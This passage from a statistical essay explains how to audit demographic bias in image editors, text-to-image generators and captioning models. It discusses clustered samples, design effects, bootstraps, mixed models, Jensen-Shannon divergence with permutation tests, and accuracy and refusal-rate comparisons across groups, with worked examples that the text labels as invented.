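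Evaluations of language models have found correlations at least this high. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which tested when models name individual people, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, built about 45 questions from each of its rules and found correlations around 0.9, so a model's answers to all the questions from one rule carried little more information than a single answer. These tasks are very different from portrait editing, so these results show only that such correlations occur in practice.

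An auditor who does have the scores should estimate the correlation separately within each racial group, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends for a similar calculation. Suppose every Indian portrait had an underlying rate of exactly 14% and every White one exactly 1%. The correct design effect would be 1, because portraits within a group would not differ. Pooling the groups would count the racial gap as variation between individual portraits, giving a correlation of about 0.06 and a design effect of 4.6. A larger racial gap would therefore produce a larger correction, making the evidence for the gap look weaker than it is.

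The human ratings are clustered too. The raters' skin tone scores differed significantly by race in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks across several groups (H = 24.7, p < 0.001). If the test used the 500 ordinary edits in the human sample, each portrait contributed about six. *Who Gets Named* uses the Rao-Scott correction for some comparisons, which divides a chi-squared statistic by the design effect. Dividing H in the same way gives a p-value of about 0.01 for a within-portrait correlation of 0.1 and 0.13 for a correlation of 0.3. A second test compared White portraits with all others and gave p = 0.020. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise that to about 0.06.

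The human scores also support the finding on lightening less than they seem to. In the earlier version's appendix, the question was whether skin tone had changed unintentionally, with answers from "No" to "Yes, significantly". If the raters saw that wording, their scores measure how much skin tone changed but not whether it became lighter.

### More edits or more portraits

Adding edits of the same portraits soon stops helping. If the results for edits of one portrait have a correlation of r, any number of those edits provides at most as much information as 1/r independent images. When r is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3 images per portrait, or 40 for twelve portraits.

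| Images in one racial group | Total images | Effective images if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 portraits, 20 edits each | 240 | 36 |
| 12 portraits, 60 edits each | 720 | 39 |
| 12 portraits, 120 edits each | 1,440 | 39 |
| 24 portraits, 30 edits each | 720 | 74 |
| 72 portraits, 10 edits each | 720 | 195 |

The first two rows cover one editor and all three editors, assuming that results from different editors are as strongly correlated as results from the same one. Under that assumption, pooling the editors triples the number of images but adds very little information about race. Using 72 portraits with ten edits each would give five times as much information as the actual design for the same computing, although the auditor would need to spread the instructions evenly over the portraits.

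Clustering weakens comparisons between racial groups, but it need not weaken comparisons between editors. Each portrait belongs to one racial group, so differences between portraits add random error to comparisons of race. But every editor worked on the same 84 portraits, including the hard ones, so comparing editors portrait by portrait removes this error. *Who Gets Named*, which likewise gave every language model the same prompts, warns that applying the usual design effect to comparisons of models would correct in the wrong direction. The evidence for Step1X-Edit's low edit success score is therefore much stronger than one would expect from 84 portraits.

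### One number per portrait

The simplest remedy is to calculate one summary for each portrait, such as how many of its 60 edits changed the person's race, and compare the summaries for the 12 portraits of Indian people with those for the 12 portraits of White people. The counts below are invented but add up to about the published totals.

| Group | Race changes in 60 edits of each portrait (invented) | Total |
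|---|---|---|
| Indian | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 20, 25 | 100 |
| White | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 7 |

The means are 8.33 and 0.58 changes per portrait, a gap of 7.75, or 12.9 percentage points. The standard deviations are 7.94 and 0.79, so the standard error of the gap is √(7.94²/12 + 0.79²/12), or about 2.30 changes, and the gap is 3.4 times its standard error. With so few portraits, the auditor should compare this ratio with a t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations. Welch's version, which does not require the two groups to have equal standard deviations, gives p = 0.006 and a 95% interval from about 4 to 21 points.

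This calculation needs no separate estimate of the correlation, because the differences between portraits already reflect it. (For the Indian portraits, the invented counts imply a correlation of about 0.13.) The result is significant but much weaker than the z of 9.7 from counting every image separately.

*DiagnosticIQ* shows that the choice of observation can change a conclusion. It compared leading models twice, first treating each question as an observation and then each rule. Using questions made the p-value for the top two models about three times too small. Using rules, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

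### Resampling whole portraits

The cluster bootstrap also keeps each portrait's edits together. It draws 12 Indian portraits at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and includes all 60 edits of each portrait drawn. It does the same for the White portraits, calculates the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps is a confidence interval. For the invented counts, it runs from about 6 to 21 points. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends resampling independent units this way, and treating the number of units as the main sample size when the correlation is uncertain. Seo and colleagues' data have 12 such units per racial group.

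Resampling works for almost any measure, including parity ratios and median scores, for which a formula may be awkward. Its main weakness is that 12 portraits give a rough picture of how much faces vary, so the intervals tend to be too narrow. This is why the lower limit is about two points higher than in the t-test. If none of the 12 Indian portraits had shown a race change, none of the resamples would have either, and the interval for that group would have had zero width.

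### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses all the images at once and includes a term for each portrait. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + racial group + editor + instruction + portrait

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The model treats the portrait terms as random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. The more the portraits vary, the more uncertain the estimated effect of race. The model can also handle portraits with different numbers of edits, or be used to test whether the racial gap is larger for some instructions than for others.

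A mixed model's estimates depend on more assumptions than a comparison of portrait averages. They may also be unstable here, because White portraits had only about seven race changes and one editor produced none. *Who Gets Named* fits a mixed model and checks its standard errors with generalised estimating equations (GEE), which estimate average effects across clusters and adjust the standard errors for correlation within them. With only 12 portraits per group, ordinary GEE standard errors tend to be too small, so the auditor would need a small-sample correction.

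### Which population the result describes

These methods give different answers partly because they support claims about different populations.

| Analysis | Population it can support a claim about |
|---|---|
| Each image counted separately | The same portraits and instructions, run again with new random seeds |
| One summary per portrait, or a bootstrap of whole portraits | Other portraits chosen in the same way, with the same 20 instructions |
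| Mixed model with random terms for portraits | Other portraits like these, with the same instructions |
| Mixed model that also has random terms for instructions and for how each instruction's effect varies by race | Other portraits and other instructions of the same kinds |

The z of 9.7 is therefore strong evidence only that the three editors treated these 12 Indian portraits differently from these 12 White ones, and even this assumes that the results do not depend on the fixed seed each editor used. Attributing the gap to race requires showing that it is larger than the gap expected between two sets of 12 faces from the same racial group.

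The word "like" in the table also needs care, because the team did not choose the portraits at random. They drew seven pools of candidates from FairFace and picked portraits by hand for even lighting, a neutral expression and a frontal pose. Seo and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as "diagnostic evidence rather than population-level prevalence estimates". The 14% therefore does not estimate how often editors change the apparent race of Indian users.

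The earlier version argued that the consistency of the patterns suggests a structural problem. All three editors changed the race of Indian portraits more often than that of White portraits, so the gap isn't specific to one editor. But all three edited the same portraits, so the gap could still come from the particular portraits used. The design is weaker still for combined groups. Indian women in their 60s, for example, are represented by one portrait, edited 60 times, and no statistical method can separate the effect of the group from the effect of that woman's face.

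The choice of population also affects the measured benefit of the team's proposed fix, which adds a description of the person's features to the instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, this reportedly lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. The average reduction across all seven groups was 0.87. But the editor's mean score was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so the average reduction over all its edits can't exceed 0.62. The figures may cover only edits that had already gone wrong, as the earlier version's appendix describes. Such edits would tend to improve on a second attempt after almost any change to the prompt. Human raters compared 500 pairs of images and found an average reduction of only 0.14 points.

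### A million edited images of 556 celebrities

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, published in August 2026 by Rahul Nair, Saurav Pandit and Hannah Kerner, evaluated about a million images. It tested five editors on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and CelebSET, and a sixth on CelebSET only. Each photograph went through up to 35 sessions per editor, with four successive changes to hair, accessories or pose in each session.

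| Collection and group | Photographs | People |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men | 244 | 208 |
| CelebA, women | 305 | 280 |
| CelebSET, lighter-skinned men | 222 | 20 |
| CelebSET, darker-skinned men | 95 | 16 |
| CelebSET, lighter-skinned women | 161 | 17 |
| CelebSET, darker-skinned women | 39 | 15 |

The clusters have several levels, since a session contains four edits, a photograph has many sessions, and a celebrity may have several photographs. The person is the highest level and matters most for a claim about groups of people. Comparing lighter-skinned men with darker-skinned women amounts to comparing two groups of 66 when counted by photographs, but it would be closer to comparing two groups of 17 if each person's photographs gave almost identical results.

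The clearest demographic gap was in overedits, which are changes nobody requested, such as a new hair colour when the instruction was only to change the hairstyle. In CelebSET, darker-skinned men had the highest rate in 23 of 24 combinations of editor and type of edit. The exception was accessory edits by Google's Nano Banana, where darker-skinned women had the highest rate. In CelebA, men had more overedits than women in 19 of 20 combinations, and older people had more than younger ones in all 20.

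Other measures showed less consistent gaps. Qwen-Edit was worse at preserving women's identity in CelebSET, and Flux-Dev was worse with darker-skinned people, but most editors carried out the requested changes about equally well for all groups. Seo and colleagues found larger racial gaps using different instructions, about occupations and vulnerability, so the two evaluations do not contradict each other.

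The published 95% intervals are very narrow. On CelebSET, Nano Banana made 19.3 overedits per 100 instructions, with a margin of 0.6 either way. That margin is consistent with treating all of the roughly 18,000 sessions as independent, although they involve only 68 people. If sessions of the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 3.

Whether this matters depends on the number of people. The next table uses results from the editor Flux Kontext Pro for sessions that mix several types of edit. The published margins imply a standard deviation between sessions of about 30 overedits per 100 instructions, and the calculation assumes this is the same in every group.

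| Comparison | Overedits per 100 instructions | z if sessions are independent | z if r = 0.3 | z if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men and women | 28.3 and 18.5 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| CelebSET, darker- and lighter-skinned men | 41.4 and 24.3 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The gender gap in CelebA would be significant even if all of a person's sessions gave the same result, because the collection includes nearly 500 people. The skin-tone gap among men in CelebSET is wider but involves only 36 people, so its significance depends more on how strongly each person's results are correlated. Darker-skinned men fared worst with all six editors, so an error in any one editor's result is less worrying, but all six editors worked on the same 16 men.

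Part of the gender gap may come from how changes were counted. The evaluation tracked eight features, including beards and moustaches, so an editor had more opportunities to make an unrequested change to a man with facial hair. This explains the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned men less well, unless one group had more facial hair in the original photographs.

The images used to check the counting method were also clustered. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the features in each image, and its answers matched those of human annotators for about 80% of 2,400 labels. Those labels came from 300 images based on just 12 photographs, three from each combination of gender and skin tone. This is enough to show that the method works reasonably well overall, but three photographs per group are too few to show whether it makes more mistakes on darker-skinned men.

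## Products drawn "for women" or "for elderly people": divergence scores and permutation tests

The portrait audits mostly counted yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an editor had lightened someone's skin. Many features, such as a car's body type or colour, have more than two possible values, so auditors often use a divergence score to summarise how two sets of pictures differ. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) does this for products. Its method, SODA (Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit), measures how a generator changes an object when the prompt says who it is for.

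The first version, from August 2025, covered 2,700 images from three generators. The expanded version covers GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX 2 Pro, Qwen Image and the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion. Each generator drew eight objects: cars, laptops, cups, backpacks, teddy bears, sofas, clocks and toasters. Each object had one neutral prompt and nine that named a group: young adults, middle-aged people, elderly people, men, women, and White, Black, Asian or Latinx people. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

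GPT Image-1 drew a sedan in all 20 neutral pictures of cars and a hatchback in all 20 for young adults. Qwen Image's backpacks were mostly olive green by default but always black for Black people, and its cars went from 95% silver to 100% white for White people. Qwen Image may have applied the words "Black" and "White" to the products, which is a different fault from stereotyping what people buy.

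### Finding and labelling the attributes

A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, proposed attributes suited to each generator and object. Every combination had eight attributes. Four were always the same: the product's colour, the background's colour, whether the product contained text, and whether the background contained text. The other four varied, and for GPT Image-1's cars they were body type, headlight design, wheel design and lighting.

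OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each image separately. For most attributes it chose from a list, such as sedan, SUV, hatchback, pickup truck or sports car. For colours it wrote free-text labels, so "navy blue" and "dark blue" could count as different values.

One member of the research team, who had not worked on the labelling method, checked 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them. Most disagreements were about subjective boundaries, such as whether lettering was brand text or part of a logo. The team also repeated the labelling for three combinations of generator and object with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. Across 27 scores, the correlations between pairs of labelling models ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The ranking of groups therefore depends little on the labelling model, although the size of the scores could still differ.

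### Jensen-Shannon divergence

SODA compares two sets of labels with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on entropy, the measure of evenness that T2I-BiasBench also uses. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of images with each value of an attribute, the entropy is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when all the images have the same value. For two sets with shares p and q, the divergence is

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

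Pooling two sets that differ produces a more varied collection than either set alone, and D measures the extra variety. D is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2, or 0.693, if the sets have no value in common. With base-2 logarithms, D is in bits and its maximum is 1.

Suppose, with invented counts, that a generator draws 20 laptops from a neutral prompt and 20 "for women".

| Prompt | Silver | Rose gold | Entropy |
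|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 4 | 0.5004 |
| For women | 10 | 10 | 0.6931 |
| Both | 26 | 14 | 0.6474 |

The divergence is 0.6474 − (0.5004 + 0.6931)/2 = 0.0507, or 0.073 bits. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) explain in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* that this divergence is the average information one item carries about which set it came from. Telling two equally likely prompts apart takes one bit, so the colour of a single laptop reveals little about its prompt.

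### The link to chi-squared

The divergence is a rescaled version of G, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is a close relative of chi-squared. G compares observed and expected counts by their ratio:

G = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

Let each group contain n images, and let m be the average of the shares p and q. The observed counts are npᵢ and nqᵢ. If the prompt makes no difference, the expected count in both groups is nmᵢ, so

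G = 2n [Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

Expanding the logarithms turns the bracket into 2H(m) − H(p) − H(q), which is 2D. So G = 4nD. With N = 2n images in total,

D = G / 2N

For the laptops, G is 80 × 0.0507, or 4.05 (p = 0.044), and the ordinary chi-squared statistic is 3.96 (p = 0.047). Both have one degree of freedom.

Geneticists have used this link for decades to find places where the composition of a DNA sequence changes. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, approximated how the score varies in random sequences. The identity still holds for groups of different sizes if each group's weight is proportional to its size. Ré and Azad (2014), in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*, weight DNA segments this way. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences*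 also uses the chi-squared curve, but adjusts it because the program tries every possible cut and keeps the one with the largest divergence. An auditor who reports only the product with the highest score needs a similar adjustment.

### A positive score without bias

If the group named in the prompt doesn't affect an attribute with K values, G averages about K − 1 for that attribute. With 20 images per group, the divergence then averages about (K − 1)/80, not zero.

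The entropy formula leads to the same result. A small sample tends to miss some of the variety a generator can produce, so its measured entropy tends to be too low. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the average shortfall, which is about (K − 1)/(2n) for n images and K values. The shortfall is therefore about (K − 1)/40 for each group of 20 images and (K − 1)/80 for the pooled 40, so subtracting the groups' average entropy from the pooled entropy overstates the difference by about (K − 1)/80.

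| Values of the attribute | Average divergence, 20 images per group | Average divergence, 100 images per group | Average square root, 20 images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

These figures are approximate, especially in the last row, where many values would appear only once or twice. They still show why raw scores for different attributes shouldn't be compared. A score of 0.05 is four times the chance average for the presence of text, which has two values, but equals the chance average for body type, which has five. An audit with 100 images per group will also produce lower scores than one with 20, even if the generators are equally biased.

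Enlarging only one group is not enough. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias for two samples of different sizes and shows that the bias depends on both sizes. Comparing 20 images "for women" with thousands of neutral ones would still leave about half of the inflation.

The table's last column matters because SODA's published scores appear to be square roots of divergences. In the first version, the gender score for car body types was 0.833. The divergence between two groups with no body type in common is ln 2, and its square root rounds to 0.833. SciPy, a standard Python library, has a function for this measure that returns the square root by default. Taking the square root makes small scores much larger, so the 0.0507 for the invented laptops becomes 0.23.

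### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how large the score would be by chance for the images in the audit. For laptops, the auditor calculates the observed score from the 20 neutral pictures and the 20 "for women" pictures. SODA averages this score over the eight attributes.

The auditor then randomly reassigns the 40 prompt labels, 20 of each kind, to the pictures. Each picture keeps its own colour, keyboard and background. Recalculating the score gives one value that could occur if the labels were unrelated to these features. There are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 pictures into two groups of 20, so SODA uses 10,000 random shuffles.

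Finally, the auditor counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed one. If that number is b, the p-value is (b + 1)/10,001. The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which is also a possible permutation. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when this type of formula is exact. Many programs leave out the 1 and can report a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that this is impossible for a complete set of permutations.

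In the invented example, colour is the only attribute, so the shuffles just divide 14 rose gold laptops between two groups.

| Rose gold laptops in the two groups, in either order | Divergence | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 8 and 6 | 0.006 | 42.1% |
| 9 and 5 | 0.022 | 22.4% |
| 10 and 4 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 11 and 3 | 0.092 | 1.7% |
| More uneven | 0.148 or more | 0.2% |

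The shuffled scores average 0.013, close to (K − 1)/80. About 9.6% of them are at least as high as the observed score, so the p-value is 0.096, about twice the 0.044 from the chi-squared curve. With two equal groups and a two-way attribute, a permutation test on the divergence is the same as Fisher's exact test and is conservative for the same reason.

The permutation test's advantage over Fisher's test appears when the scores are more complicated. A rose gold laptop may also tend to have a pink background, so the eight attributes are related, and no simple formula gives the distribution of their average divergence. Shuffling whole pictures preserves those relationships. It also accounts for rare colours, which would violate Cochran's rule in a chi-squared test. Using bits instead of natural logarithms doesn't change the p-value, and a test on the average of the divergences' square roots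 is as valid as one on the average of the divergences themselves.

The test assumes that the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, any assignment of the labels to the pictures is equally likely. Independent runs of an unchanged generator satisfy this. Shuffling single pictures would be wrong if several were edits of one original, or if the company updated its product after the auditor had generated the neutral set. Random shuffling also adds a small error. With 10,000 shuffles, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.01 is typically off by no more than about 0.001.

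### Results for 360 comparisons

Five generators, eight objects and nine groups give 360 comparisons with a neutral prompt. Of these, 269 were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 3.6. All 269 would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%. For each generator and object, all nine groups are compared with the same 20 neutral pictures, so the tests are not independent, but this dependence can't explain a total this large.

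| Generator | Average score | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 0.315 | 70 of 72 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.306 | 52 of 72 |
| FLUX 2 Pro | 0.273 | 67 of 72 |
| Qwen Image | 0.241 | 62 of 72 |
| SDXL | 0.216 | 18 of 72 |

Each average in the table covers a generator's 72 published scores. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* describes the significance counts as consistent with the scores, but Imagen 4 has the second-highest average and only the fourth-highest count. The comparison between generators is also uneven because half of the attributes can differ from one generator to another.

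A significant result shows that the pictures changed when the prompt named a group, but not that the group itself caused the change, since adding any phrase to a prompt might alter a product. Generating another 20 images with a phrase such as "for customers" would provide a useful control. Comparing two named groups directly also reduces this problem, and SODA has a separate score for that.

The paper's other main finding is that neutral prompts produce objects most like those for middle-aged and White people. Middle-aged people had the lowest average divergence score, 0.222, and elderly people the highest, 0.302. Only 20 of the 40 comparisons for middle-aged people were significant, the fewest of any group. The evidence is weaker for White people. Their average of 0.234 was the lowest of the four ethnic groups, but 31 of their 40 comparisons were significant, against 27 for Asian people.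 The low score for middle-aged people may also mean only that "middle-aged" is a weak cue that rarely changes how an object is drawn.

### Is SDXL less biased or harder to test?

SDXL had 18 significant results, far more than the 0.7 expected by chance, so it does change some products for some groups. In the other 54 cases, it may not change the product, or 20 images may have been too few to detect a change.

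SDXL's average score is only slightly below Qwen Image's, yet Qwen Image has more than three times as many significant results. Qwen Image's score of 0.149 for laptops for Latinx people was significant, but SDXL's higher score of 0.277 for sofas for young adults was not. SDXL's pictures vary more from one run to the next, so two sets from the same prompt would differ more by chance.

That variety also reduces power. If a generator draws every neutral laptop in silver but 6 of 20 laptops "for women" in rose gold, the permutation test gives p = 0.02. The generator in the earlier example also drew six more rose gold laptops for women (10 instead of 4), but its p-value was 0.096.

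SDXL's results suggest that much of its score is due to chance. The first version of the paper measured concentration, which is 1 if all 20 pictures have the same value. The objects SDXL drew most uniformly had the lowest average scores in the expanded audit.

| SDXL's object | Concentration, first version | Average score, expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.327 | 0.245 |
| Cup | 0.351 | 0.226 |
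| Backpack | 0.425 | 0.218 |
| Laptop | 0.626 | 0.207 |
| Teddy bear | 0.777 | 0.167 |

This pattern is only suggestive with five objects, but small-sample inflation would produce it. If the scores are square roots, an average of 0.216 is also close to what an unbiased generator would get on attributes with five values.

So SDXL's true divergence is probably lower than its published average and lower than that of the other generators, but this doesn't make SDXL fair. The paper also counts cases where the most common value changes between two prompts, provided that one value covers at least 70% of the pictures under each. It reports 36 such cases for GPT Image-1 and none for SDXL, but a generator with varied output seldom meets the 70% condition, whether or not it is biased.

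SDXL also follows instructions less reliably. In the first version, 112 of its 900 pictures broke the prompt's rules, for instance by showing several objects or including people. A generator that ignores "no people" may also ignore "for women", which would lower its score even if nobody had tried to reduce stereotyping.

An auditor could get a clearer answer by subtracting the average shuffled score from the observed one, which removes most of the inflation in the divergence and uses only scores the permutation test has already produced. Generating 100 pictures per prompt would reduce the inflation to a fifth and give the test more power. Both changes would help most with SDXL.

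### When all 20 pictures are the same

The paper reports that in 852 cases (26.6%), all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute, as with FLUX 2 Pro's rose gold laptops for women. The percentage implies a total of about 3,200 cases, which is the number of combinations of generator, object, prompt and attribute if the neutral prompts are included. Uniformity is therefore not always a sign of stereotyping. In one of the paper's examples, GPT Image-1 drew only sedans for both middle-aged people and the neutral prompt, so the divergence for that attribute is zero.

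A low divergence can also hide a loss of variety. When the team added an instruction to avoid stereotypical styles, FLUX 2 Pro's pictures for different groups became more alike but stayed varied. GPT Image-1's pictures also became more alike, but mainly because it drew nearly the same product every time. Both changes would look like improvements on a divergence score, so an auditor testing a remedy should also report the entropy within each group.

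## Captions and descriptions of people: accuracy by group and paired tests

In *Women Also Snowboard* (2018), a formative study of demographic bias in image captions, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues tried to stop captioning models from guessing a person's gender from the surrounding scene. In 2021, Dora Zhao, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky extended the work to race and released gender labels for photographs in COCO, a widely used image collection.

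With such labels, an auditor can check whether a caption is correct. A caption that calls a woman "a man" is wrong, but a picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" has no correct gender to check against. The auditor can therefore compare how often captions are right for each group, as well as how often a word or a refusal occurs.

### Demographic parity and equal accuracy

These two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical example, a model captions 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and each group is half doctors and half nurses.

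| Group | Doctors called "doctor" | Nurses called "doctor" | All called "doctor" | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Women | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The word "doctor" is equally common in captions of men and women, so the demographic parity difference is zero. But accuracy and recall (the share of real doctors whom the model labels as doctors) are both 90% for men and 60% for women.

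A perfectly accurate model can also fail demographic parity. If 60 of the men and 30 of the women were holding surfboards, it would mention surfboards twice as often for men. Parity is therefore a poor standard for captions unless the auditor has balanced what the photographs of each group show.

Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small group. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six models that fill in the words of an answer in parallel instead of from left to right. On labelled FairFace photographs, accuracy fell to nearly zero for underrepresented racial groups. A test can detect a failure that extreme with very few images. If a model were right about all five people in one group and wrong about all five in another, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.008.

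### Right, wrong or unstated

A caption can also omit gender, and an auditor has to decide how to score it. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* counts such captions as correct. A caption counts as an error only if it names the wrong gender or both genders, since each photograph shows one person. The study also reports the reveal rate, the share of captions that mention gender. Subtracting the error rate from the reveal rate gives recall, here the share of captions that state only the labelled gender.

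The main test set contains 1,065 photographs of men and 1,065 of women from COCO. The team kept a photograph only if the human gender label agreed with the gender in its existing captions, which removed many of the hard cases. They then used word lists to determine the gender in each new caption. The published percentages for Idefics3, one of the six models, convert into these counts.

| Person in the photograph | Labelled gender stated | Wrong gender or both | No gender stated |
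|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 691 (64.9%) | 1 (0.1%) | 373 (35.0%) |
| Woman | 850 (79.8%) | 19 (1.8%) | 196 (18.4%) |

The study classes Idefics3 as biased in favour of men because it makes more errors on women than on men, by 19 to 1. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.00004). But the model's recall is 15 points higher for women. Both results are correct. Someone searching an archive for pictures of men would miss a third of them, while a woman is much more likely than a man to be described as the wrong gender.

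### Adding examples to the prompt

In-context learning means putting a few examples, here photographs with captions, in the prompt without retraining the model. The team used zero, two, four, six or eight examples and varied who appeared in them. The table shows recall and error rates for Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model. All rows except the first are averages over five runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Recall, men | Recall, women | Errors, men | Errors, women |
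|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 chosen at random | 80.5% | 82.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 chosen at random | 89.5% | 92.4% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 8 chosen at random | 88.4% | 92.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 8, half men and half women | 87.0% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 8, men only | 87.1% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 8, women only | 84.7% | 95.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Without example captions, Phi-3.5-vision looks almost perfectly fair, with no errors on men and one on women, but it mentioned gender in only about a fifth of its captions. Every example caption contained a gendered word, so recall probably jumped when examples were added more because the model imitated them than because it recognized gender better.

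The last two rows support the study's main finding. Examples showing only men raise the error rate for women, and examples showing only women raise it for men. The gap in error rates is roughly two points in both cases, in opposite directions, but the gap in recall is half a point with men-only examples and almost 11 points with women-only ones.

The effect is much stronger when the model has to choose a pronoun. In one task, models completed phrases such as "The doctor and his/her patient". When all eight examples showed men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women, compared with 9.7% when the examples showed only women. The gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference to answers about other details of a photograph, such as whether the person was sitting.

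### Five runs and one photograph

The five runs differed only in which examples the team drew. The models always picked the most probable next word, so the same photograph and examples would give the same caption. With two random examples, Phi-3.5-vision's reveal rate for men averaged 80.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs. Sampling 1,065 photographs would alone give a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the choice of examples affects the rate far more than the choice of photographs.

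For a claim about examples in general, the sample size is five, the number of runs, regardless of how many photographs each run includes. A 95% interval for the mean is the observed mean ± 2.78 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation between runs and 2.78 comes from the t distribution for five observations. The gap in error rates, men minus women, was +2.14 points with eight women-only examples (s = 1.13) and −1.88 with men-only ones (s = 1.03). The intervals are 0.7 to 3.5 and −3.2 to −0.6, so the shift in both directions is well supported for this model. With random examples, the interval is −2.3 to 0.2, which includes zero.

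The study also reports that examples chosen for their similarity to the photograph gave Phi-3.5-vision more male bias than men-only examples did, with gaps of −2.25 and −2.35. This smaller comparison is weaker because each gap comes from a single run and differs from the men-only average by less than half a standard deviation.

A second captioning set, DCI, has only 119 photographs per gender, so one photograph changes a gender's error rate by 0.84 percentage points. In the study, three models show bias in opposite directions on COCO and DCI when given no examples.

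| Model | COCO errors, men and women | DCI errors, men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1 and 11 of 1,065 | 4 and 3 of 119 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 5 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Each DCI gap in the table is a difference of one photograph. Of the six comparisons, only Qwen-VL's gap on COCO is significant (p ≈ 0.006). The counts are compatible with a real reversal, but in the other five comparisons they are also compatible with no difference.

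The team's proposed remedy replaces the example photographs with generated images but keeps the original captions. This also made most models mention gender less often, which automatically lowers the error rate. The team therefore recalculated the gaps using only captions that stated a gender, and found smaller gaps for three of the four models. The largest improvement was 0.9 points, for Phi-3.5-vision with eight women-only examples. The published comparison has no standard deviations, so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller changes is due to chance.

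### Refusing to describe a person

Captioning models, like image generators, can refuse requests. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models to describe people from five groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and at different rates for different groups.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
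| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

These are percentages of requests, not of people. The team paired each group's ten generated images with ten prompts and asked for ten answers for each pair, giving 1,000 answers per group. If each percentage covers all 1,000, an ordinary chi-squared test comparing Asian and Black subjects for Qwen2-VL gives a statistic of 48.4, with a p-value below one in a billion.

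That test isn't valid, because the answers are clustered by image. With 100 answers per image, the design effect is 1 + 99r, where r is the correlation between answers about the same image.

| Assumed correlation | Chi-squared after correction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | below 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.21 |

The difference stops being significant at a correlation (r) of about 0.12. Every group received the same prompts, so r should measure only the similarity that remains after accounting for the prompt. A t-test on the refusal rates for the 20 separate images would show whether the difference is significant. It would be if the rates within each group had a standard deviation below about 16 points. Asian and Black subjects also had the highest and lowest refusal rates of the five groups, so comparing them exaggerates the gap.

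Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian subjects, but it saw the same generated images as Qwen2-VL. A test on new pictures is better evidence. Liao and colleagues repeated the audit with ten real FairFace photographs per group and report that the refusal gaps persisted in both models, although they don't give the rates.

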